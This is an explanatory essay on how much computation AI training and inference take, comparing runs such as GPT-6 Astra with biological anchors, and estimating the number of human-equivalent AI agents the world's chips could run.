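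Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 paper raised a different problem, which is that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Suppose it evolves on only one in a billion planets that have simple animals. The inhabitants of that planet might conclude that 10^41 FLOP is enough, but a researcher who re-ran the process would usually fail, and would need about 10^50 FLOP on average to succeed. As evidence against such extreme luck, Shulman and Bostrom pointed to octopuses and crows, which developed impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors. People would exist to ask the question even if those abilities had never evolved, so they suggest that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not rare accidents. The problem doesn't affect the lifetime anchor, because billions of babies have grown into capable adults.

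### How large are actual training runs?

OpenAI's models have taken increasing amounts of computation to train. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts GPT-1 (2018) at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, GPT-2 (2019) at 5 × 10^21, GPT-3.5 (2022) at 2.6 × 10^24 and GPT-4 (2023) at 2.1 × 10^25. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. The previous largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, which the research institute Epoch AI had put at about 5 × 10^26.

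Leading developers rarely publish these numbers, so Epoch estimates them from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the time taken. Where those details are also missing, it may infer the figure from the model's test scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the margin of error is a factor of three either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no figure, so a larger run than Astra's may already have taken place. For example, none of the seven largest estimates is for an Anthropic model.

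The figures also leave out the experiments that come before the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. Similarly, the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP covers the computation one brain does while it learns, but not the evolution that produced the brain.

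| Estimate | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's run |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | about 1/900 |
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 11 |
| Neural network, 32-second horizon | 10^31 | 11,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 million |
| Neural network, nine-hour horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 32 million |
| All human thinking so far | 10^35 | 100 million |
| Neural network, one-year horizon | 10^38 | 100 billion |
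| Evolution | 10^41 | 100 trillion |

### What today's models imply for the anchors

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the start of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Astra therefore still fails more than a quarter of these computer tasks, although it solves mathematics problems that almost no one can.

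Cotra assumed the methods of 2020, so comparing Astra with the anchors requires a correction. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of three each year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 700, so Astra's run would correspond to roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This correction is rough, because researchers measure such gains on narrower results than human-level ability.

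The unadjusted lifetime figure was clearly too low for AI as companies have built it, since GPT-3.5 used more than twice as much computation and was far below human level. The adjusted figure of 10^28 is harder to judge. Astra's run is about 70 times larger after the correction, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. But a new ability could take years to affect the economy, so slow growth is only weak evidence that 10^28 was too low.

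The 32-second horizon, at 10^31 FLOP, fits Astra best, since that is only about 15 times Astra's corrected figure. If training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving at their current pace, a run equivalent to 10^31 FLOP would come about a year after Astra.

The estimates with longer horizons now look too high for most intellectual work. They assume that a model learns to do long tasks mainly by practising on long tasks. Yet AI systems trained largely to predict the next token have managed work as long as translating a 500,000-line program. This supports the view, which Cotra described but initially found less convincing, that text prediction teaches most of the useful concepts and a little further training extends them to longer work. The longer horizons could still apply to the abilities that models lack. Cotra thought that learning complex new skills over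 months or years, as a new employee does, was especially likely to need training with long horizons.

The genome anchor has lost much of its purpose, because developers reached these abilities without finding a genome-like design. The evolutionary total is still a valid upper bound, but it is so far above the computation used to train models like Astra that it no longer helps to predict training requirements. Astra's training run used more computation than Carey's simulated childhood, even at the higher brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s. GPT-4's run had already passed Carey's milestone of 300 years of Go at the central estimate, but at the higher estimate that milestone still requires ten times the computation of Astra's run.

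These results partly support Yudkowsky. Most of the models' ability came from predicting human writing, which neither a growing child nor evolution does. The anchors cover seventeen orders of magnitude, so almost any plausible result would have fallen between two of them, as the corrected figure for Astra does.

### How a model inherits what people found out

Astra's training took about 100 million times less computation than human brains have done in all of history. Most of that difference arises because paid research accounts for only about 2 × 10^30 FLOP of the human total. Astra's training still took about 2,000 times less computation than that research, mainly because a model can be trained on the results of research without repeating the work.

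Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses after about five years of work on the orbit of Mars. One brain does around 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. A sentence stating the result is about 30 tokens long. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, about three times as much as inference, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to train on the sentence, which is less than a second of one brain's activity. Even if the fact appears in 10,000 different training passages, training on them takes nearly 100,000 times less computation than Kepler's brain did over the five years. The model also doesn't have to repeat Kepler's failed attempts, or the work of everyone who studied planetary orbits before him without finding the answer.

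DeepMind's Go programs show the same saving on a small scale. The original AlphaGo began by studying 160,000 games between strong human players, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. Carey notes that AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player, so the human games reduced the training required but were not needed to reach the highest level.

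Because of this inheritance, the computation used in training is a poor guide to how much original discovery takes. A model can learn everything in a physics textbook with a tiny fraction of the computation that physicists needed to discover it, but nobody has written down the results it would need to go further. To find them, it has to do something closer to what Kepler did. Developers have started to train models this way through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt worked. Each lesson then takes at least one full attempt, and often many.

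### Why a model needs more text than a child

AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, took in as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience. People speak at about 2.5 words per second, so a child who hears three hours of speech a day has heard about 100 million words by the age of ten. GPT-3's training text contained more than 2,000 times as many words.

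Part of the explanation is that evolution has already equipped children with some knowledge. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language, and how objects behave, while a language model starts from random parameters. The human genome is too small to hold many detailed facts, though. GPT-3's parameters take up several hundred times as much storage.

Children also learn from much more than words. A child who hears "cup" can usually see one and pick it up, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn about cups from what people have written. The model also learns far more subjects than a ten-year-old, such as tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages, and a fair comparison would include the reading needed to learn them.

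Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a child's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about the same amount of computation by the age of ten, but over 2,000 times more for each word it hears than GPT-3 did for each word of training text. Much of the child's computation goes to sight and movement. Even so, a system that needs more text does not necessarily need more computation, and developers had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful and chips were expensive.

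### How far away is a run as large as human history?

Human-level AI may never require a training run that uses as much computation as all the thinking in history, about 10^35 FLOP, but recent growth shows how far off such a run is. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Starting from Astra, training runs would reach 10^35 FLOP in about eleven and a half years at fivefold growth and a little over thirteen at fourfold growth, which would be between 2038 and 2040. If the estimate of the brain's computation is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by about three years. Better algorithms would not bring the date forward, because the target is a number of operations rather than a level of ability.

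The computation used to train OpenAI's largest models has grown more slowly than this. Astra used about 45 times as much as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so growth was about threefold a year. At that pace, a training run of 10^35 FLOP is nearly seventeen years away.

Power supply could slow growth further. Bhatia reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, and that researchers expect it to match New York's current consumption by 2030. Eight to ten more doublings would raise it to between 250 and 1,000 times that amount.

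Text would also run short. Developers usually increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion, so a run with 100 million times as much computation as Astra's would need about 10,000 times as much data. People have not written nearly that much. Most of the data would have to come from AI systems, as AlphaGo Zero's training games did, or from recordings of the physical world.

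## What would a very fast training run change?

Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to expect each to achieve 40% of its rated 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate the site performs 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It would take about an hour to do the 10^24 FLOP that one brain does in 32 years, and 11 million years to do the 10^35 FLOP of all human thinking.

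Colossus 2, in Memphis, has since overtaken New Carlisle. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which cuts the two times to 28 minutes and 5.4 million years. The site's computers draw 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, so in 28 minutes they would use about a hundred times the energy a brain uses in 32 years.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

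These times assume that any number of chips can share the work equally well. But training is a series of updates, each of which adjusts the model's parameters to suit one batch of text. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so it can't begin until that one has finished. A run therefore lasts at least as long as the number of updates multiplied by the shortest time one update can take.

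Developers can reduce the number of updates by putting more text into each batch, but only up to a point. The adjustment calculated from one batch is an estimate of the adjustment that all the data would give, much as a poll estimates the result of an election. A small batch gives a noisy estimate. A bigger batch averages out the noise, but once the estimate is nearly exact, more text hardly improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this as a formula:

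improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the right adjustment varies between examples. When the batch size equals the noise scale, each update achieves half the maximum improvement. This is roughly the critical batch size, at which a run takes twice the minimum number of updates and uses twice the minimum data. A batch ten times larger would take only 45% fewer updates but use 5.5 times as much data.

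The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured about 20 for a small network that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of house numbers, and at least 10 million for OpenAI's system that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The critical batch size also typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because once a model has learned the obvious patterns, it needs more examples to detect the subtle ones. Training can therefore use more chips at once on hard tasks than on easy ones, and more late in a run than at the start.

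Each update also takes a minimum time, however many chips share it. A language model's layers have to run in order, because each layer uses the output of the one before. The chips go forwards through the layers to make predictions, then backwards to calculate the adjustments. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) assume 100 layers with two large multiplications per layer in each direction, or 400 in sequence for every update. They allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, about half for the chip to start and finish the job and half for the chips to exchange results. At that speed, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

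They also assume batches of 4 million tokens and a common rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. That requires about 460,000 updates, which take at least 27 minutes.

| Size of run | FLOP | Colossus 2 at 40% of rated speed | Minimum time with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 28 minutes | 27 minutes |
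| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 18 days | 14 hours |
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 6.5 months | 2 days |
| All paid research so far | 2 × 10^30 | 107 years | 27 days |
| All human thinking so far | 10^35 | 5.4 million years | 16 years |

For all but the smallest run in the table, a shortage of chips matters far more than the minimum time.

Moving data slows training well before a run reaches the minimum time. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times. Multiplying two d-by-d grids of numbers takes about 2d³ FLOP but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Spreading a run over more chips gives each chip smaller grids, until the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

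Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100s becomes inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and impossible above about 2 × 10^31. In their simplified equations, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed, which implies that an efficient run of 10^24 FLOP needs roughly half a day. Colossus 2 would therefore take far longer than 28 minutes. Its operator would do better to give the run a few per cent of the chips for half a day and use the rest for other work.

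These limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and they depend heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* discusses a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed slower growth. With the faster growth, three-month runs stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If the same rule held for a run of 10^35 FLOP, far beyond the scale of any model used to test it, the minimum training time would fall from 16 years to about five months. Finishing in that time would take nearly eight trillion H100s running at full speed.

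Better hardware seems less likely to help. According to Epoch AI, the delay in starting a calculation or passing on its result has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance. In 2024, Epoch expected developers to reach the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years. Astra's run was about a twentieth of that size, so at four- or fivefold growth a year, developers would reach the limit about two years after Astra.

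### Why real runs last for months

Developers have used faster computers to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. In 2017, researchers at Google trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 8 chips in 12 hours. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips over two months. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 40% a year in a sample of 38 leading language models released since 2020.

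A run can be too long to be worth doing, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* considers a researcher who must finish a model by a fixed date and has to decide when to begin. Starting earlier gives the run more time but ties it to older technology. Epoch's later estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. If the run lasts d years, the useful computation by the deadline is proportional to:

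d × 4.05^(−d)

This is greatest when d is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Running somewhat longer than that loses little, since a twelve-month run still achieves 94% of the maximum, but a three-month run achieves only 67%. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates, Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at between 6 and 14 months. It expects the largest runs to reach that limit around May 2027, though its range extends to September 2029.

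Commenters on *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong objected that developers can upgrade hardware and software during a run. Epoch has since accepted that developers can add new chips partway through. A major change to the model's design is harder to make without starting again, so the limit on a run's length probably still holds when designs are changing quickly.

The limit on training time would also become tighter if AI systems sped up AI research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.6 months. Anyone who trained for longer would finish with a model that a rival could match by starting later.

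### What developers could do with short runs

A finished model can learn a new field much faster than a person can. Suppose the field has 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, a billion tokens in all. A person reading 250 words per minute would take 25 working years to read them once. Training a model with a trillion parameters on them takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which one per cent of Colossus 2 could do in 17 minutes. Twenty passes would take less than six hours. Mastering a field also takes practice on its problems, which could need far more computation than the reading. But every copy of the model would have the new knowledge as soon as the operator loaded the new parameters.

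Faster training also lets developers experiment more with how they train models. In the 18 days that Colossus 2 would need for a run like Astra's, it could do 940 runs of 10^24 FLOP, many of them side by side, and each could test a different design or selection of training text. A developer can train the same model repeatedly from the same starting point, changing one thing each time, whereas a school that changes how it teaches reading has to wait years to see how the pupils do as adults and can't teach the same child twice. The design that works best at 10^24 FLOP may not work best at 10^27, so developers still need some large runs to check the results.

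Frequent retraining would also keep models up to date. A model that takes four months to train lacks any new information from those months that its developers did not add to the training text along the way, while the training text of a model updated overnight could include yesterday's research.

### How copies pool what they learn

Copies of a model can share what they learn in a way that people cannot. If a thousand copies with identical parameters each work on different problems, each can calculate how its own experience should change the parameters. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies remain identical and each learns from the work of all the others. Developers already do this within a training run and call it data parallelism. OpenAI's Dota system learned from tens of thousands of games running at once.

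Two people can't average the connections in their brains, because no connection in one corresponds to a particular connection in the other. They have to put what they know into words, which loses most of a skill such as recognising a suspicious X-ray. Talking also takes longer as a group grows. If a thousand colleagues each report to the others for one minute, each spends nearly 17 hours listening. In a well-organised network, by contrast, each copy of a model needs to receive only about two numbers per parameter for each shared update, whether ten or ten thousand copies take part.

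The critical batch size limits how much this pooling achieves, so a million copies do not learn a million times faster than one. If ten thousand copies spend the day answering similar complaints about late parcels, most of them calculate nearly the same adjustment, and averaging all ten thousand is hardly better than averaging a hundred. Pooling helps most when the copies do varied and difficult work, where each one's experience contains something the others' lacks.

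### Continual learning in 2026

Most AI systems in use in 2026 do not learn from their work the way a new employee does. A developer usually trains a model, releases it, and leaves its parameters fixed until the next version. A copy of the model can save notes and reread them later, which works well for a customer's preferences or the layout of a program. But notes are a poor substitute for practice, because reading about a skill, such as playing the violin, does not teach someone to do it.

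Continual learning means updating a model's parameters while it is in use, without damaging what it already knows. This is hard because training a neural network only on new material tends to make it worse at older tasks. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes more computation. Real-world work also seldom has a clear measure of success, and some users would deliberately teach a model bad habits. Copies that each learn from their own customer soon have different parameters, which makes them less efficient to run together and harder to average.

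For now, experience mostly passes from one version of a model to the next through the training data. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already selecting or writing better data for their successors. Faster training would shorten this cycle. Suppose a million copies each produce a million tokens of useful experience a day. Training a trillion-parameter model on all of it would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or just under three hours on Colossus 2, ignoring delays from moving data. An operator could do this every night, so the copies would start each morning with a million copy-days of new experience. This would come close to continual learning, but a copy would still repeat its mistakes until that night's training.

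### Does fast training compress centuries of learning?

In some fields, training runs have already fitted many years of experience into a short time. AlphaGo Zero got through nearly 300 years of Go within days. The Dota system did this by running games in parallel. Even at the speed people play, 20,000 simultaneous games would provide 55 years of play every day. In both cases, a computer could supply new experience as fast as the model could learn from it, and could immediately determine which side had won.

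Mathematics and much of programming also meet this condition, because a computer can check a proof or run a test in seconds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

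Where no such check exists, models depend more on existing data, and training faster would exhaust it sooner. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, audio and video. A run of 10^35 FLOP would need 29 to 1,400 times as many tokens.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may get past such a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate through interaction with simulations and the real world. The extra computation is modest if most of the data is useful. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so if a model learned from everything it wrote, generating the data would add only about a third to the run's computation. If only one attempt in thirty is worth learning from, generating the data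 takes about ten times as much computation as the training, and making the training faster barely shortens the whole process.

A simulator also has to be accurate about whatever the model is supposed to learn. The rules of Go are complete, so anything a program discovers by playing a simulated game is true of the real one. But a simulated cell contains only the biology its programmers understood, and their mistakes. A model could spend a thousand simulated years testing drugs on it and learn treatments that don't work in real cells.

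Real experience can still accumulate quickly when it comes in short episodes. Ten thousand robots that fold laundry for a year gather ten thousand robot-years of practice, and if they pool it, each robot gets all of it. But no number of copies can gather ten years of evidence about one patient in less than ten years.

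## How many human-equivalents can the world's AI chips run?

The number of copies that a developer can run on the hardware that trained a model depends on how much text the model trained on, how long the training took and how fast each copy works. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes about 2. Suppose that a model with N parameters trains on D tokens in T seconds, and that each copy then processes r tokens per second:

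training hardware = 6ND / T FLOP/s

one copy = 2Nr FLOP/s

number of copies = (6ND / T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (rT)

The number of copies that the training hardware can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model ten times larger needs ten times as much hardware both to train in the same time and to run each copy.

If a training run processes 10^14 tokens in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, and each copy processes 10 tokens per second, slightly faster than a person thinks in words, the formula gives 3 million copies. For a model with a trillion parameters, training takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about two-thirds of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The hardware must therefore perform 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and each copy needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

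The result also makes sense when measured in years of experience. One copy working at 10 tokens per second would need about 317,000 years to process the training data. Running the model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so the computation used for training could run one copy for about 950,000 years. The developer can instead run 3 million copies for four months or 950,000 copies for a year.

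### Why real chips run fewer copies

The formula assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. In training, a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. A copy writing an answer produces one token at a time, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for each token. Operators reduce this waste by serving hundreds of users together, so that the chips can use each fetched parameter for all of them.

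They can't share everything, though. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it is working with, called its context, and must read them back before writing each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so N in the formula is 32 billion. All its parameters together take up 500 gigabytes. The stored results for a context of 8,000 tokens take up about 0.28 gigabytes, so those for 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents easily reach, would take up about 4.5 gigabytes. When a rack of chips serves about 110 such agents, fetching their stored results takes as long as fetching the model.

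Copies also use compute to read. In ordinary use, a model reads roughly eight tokens for every token it writes. If r counts only the tokens a copy writes, each one takes about nine times as much compute as the formula assumes, so the chips can run about 330,000 copies instead of 3 million. Operators save some of this compute by reusing stored results for text the model has already read.

Because of delays like these, Epoch AI assumed in 2025 that OpenAI's chips achieved only 5% to 30% of their rated speed when running models. Training runs achieve about 40%. At 10% of its rated speed, the hardware in the example would run 750,000 copies, even if the copies had nothing to read.

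### Estimates from before 2025

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Under the formula, running 300 million copies for a year would require training on about 3 × 10^16 tokens, more than the highest estimate of the data developers will have by 2030. Karnofsky's claim fits better with the biological anchors that forecasters were using at the time. Cotra's figure for a 32-second horizon was a training run of 10^31 FLOP, which is as much computation as 300 million brains do in a year at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

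Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from GPT-4 to estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-6 could run 30 million copies of it. Davidson assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 115 days, which requires hardware that performs 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson expected each new generation of GPT to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and so to run ten times as many copies on its own training hardware.

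Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a higher estimate in 2024, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the computation needed for each token flat as models improved, and that a person thinks at only 100 tokens per minute. Using 100 tokens per minute in the formula instead of 10 per second is alone enough to raise the result sixfold, from 3 million copies to 18 million.

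Assumptions about how much computation each copy needs matter far more. Suppose a developer trains a human-level model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, on hardware performing 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain, the hardware can run 23 million copies. If generating a token takes no more computation than it reportedly did with GPT-4, about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, the hardware can run nearly 7 billion copies at 10 tokens per second. If the ratio of training computation to running computation is the same as it was for GPT-3, it can run only about 10,000. This lowest figure is flawed because it assumes that the new model also trains on just 300 billion tokens, when developers have greatly increased the amount of training data since GPT-3.

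Byrnes objects to counting only the hardware from one training run. If copies could do any skilled job that people do remotely, their owner could outbid nearly every other customer for rented computers, and use the profits to rent more until the copies were running on most of the world's chips. Byrnes would therefore divide all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s. But this expansion would take time, so any count for the first months would be much lower than for later years. Cloud companies have contracts with other customers, the copies would have to find clients before they earned anything, and a government might forbid their owner to run them on machines it did not control.

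The first human-level system could also need an unusually large amount of computation. Developers may reach human level by having a weaker model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each step, or by having many copies work on one problem. If it takes a thousand copies to do one person's job, a million copies are only a thousand human-equivalents. Developers would have strong reasons to make the system more efficient, and the system itself could help, so this limit might not last long.

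### OpenAI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first used hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models in their own software gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

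A person's working day is harder to measure in tokens. People think at around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 80 million human workers.

Epoch AI's alternative method compares the work that people and models complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has timed people on programming tasks and given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of human work is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. By this measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million human workers.

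Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but less than 0.1% of the world's population.

Using the brain estimate instead gives a much lower number. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP would match about 100,000 people. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of about 70. That ratio is still too high, because the token methods cover eight hours of a person's day and the brain method covers all twenty-four. Over eight hours, a brain does 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, so OpenAI's hardware could match about 350,000 people at work, a twentieth of the 7 million.

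| How to measure one person's working day | Amount per day | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's programming tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain estimate, eight hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| Brain estimate, twenty-four hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 100,000 |

### All the chips shipped by the end of 2027

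Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, extended the count from one company to the whole industry. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need to fetch data quickly, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

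Agents running day and night on the world's AI chips would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if they used the most capable models. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a forty-hour working week, so this is about 33 to 170 million agents at a time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents nearly 2 billion agents as an upper bound because the estimate assumes that they run on efficient models.

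The work of eight billion agents, the upper bound, equals only about a third of humanity's waking hours, because people also think outside working hours. The agents would get through 1.9 billion years of activity per year, while living people get through 8.2 billion, or about 5.5 billion without sleep. At that rate, the agents would need more than a thousand years to match the 2 trillion person-years of human history. All the paid research ever done took roughly 300 million working years, and the frontier agents could match those hours in five months to just over two years.

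The estimates of 33 million and 1.9 billion agents differ because they assume different AI models running on the same chips. In the AgentPerf benchmark, which uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million chips. If those chips can run only 33 to 170 million frontier agents, each chip could run one to five.

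The benchmark is more realistic than a count of operations. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes an agent as a long programming session, with reasoning and tool use, that stays active throughout the test. NVIDIA reports results for agents that each receive 20 or 60 tokens per second, so they write at least twice as fast as people think in words. On GB300 chips, a megawatt supports about 61,000 agents, or 16 watts each, a little less than a human brain uses. All 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts, as much as 25 sites like Colossus 2.

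The H200, an older Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, ran only 1.4 agents. A GB300 runs about 41 times as many, although it does at most 15 times as many operations per second, and only with a less precise number format. The rest of the gain comes from improvements like faster memory and better connections between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds the same pattern across the industry, with inference capacity growing 4.6-fold while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Dividing the world's FLOP/s by a fixed number of FLOP/s per copy can miss improvements of this size.

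Li and Bye also assume that all the chips run agents. In 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its hardware to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If the industry did the same, the number of frontier agents would fall to between 15 and 75 million. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips unused beyond 2027.

### Could chips already write as much as humanity thinks?

A person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, so 8.2 billion people would think about 2 × 10^15 tokens a day. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about 23 billion tokens per second.

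Epoch AI has estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It counted the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It checked its theoretical calculation against 111 test runs of an almost identical model. Communication between chips and other delays reduced the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000 when requests were short, and longer requests reduced it much further.

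| Text read for every 1,000 tokens written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Share of humanity's 23 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 88% |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 26% |
| 128,000 tokens (long coding session) | 500 million | 2% |

On short requests, the chips of 2025 could nearly have matched the verbal thought of everyone alive. Capacity is more than tripling each year, so the chips of 2026 should exceed it. But careful work usually needs long contexts. An engineer changing one part of a large program must remember how the other parts work, and an agent doing the same needs much of the program in its context. The 2% figure is more relevant to this kind of work.

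The human estimate is also low, because it counts only eight hours of thinking a day. Counting all sixteen waking hours would double it to 46 billion tokens per second and halve every percentage in the table.

Actual use was much lower than capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion tokens per second for all AI providers, most of which the models read rather than wrote. If they read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they wrote about 560 million per second, or 2% of humanity's verbal thought. Whether reading should also count is debatable, but a person reading a contract is thinking. Including the models' reading raises the share to 22%.

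### Why tokens and brain estimates disagree

At the 4-bit precision used for running models, the same 3.4 million chips are rated at a combined 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about 0.5% of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s for all living human brains. Measured in tokens, the chips could match up to 88% of humanity's thinking, a share about 170 times larger than the FLOP/s comparison gives.

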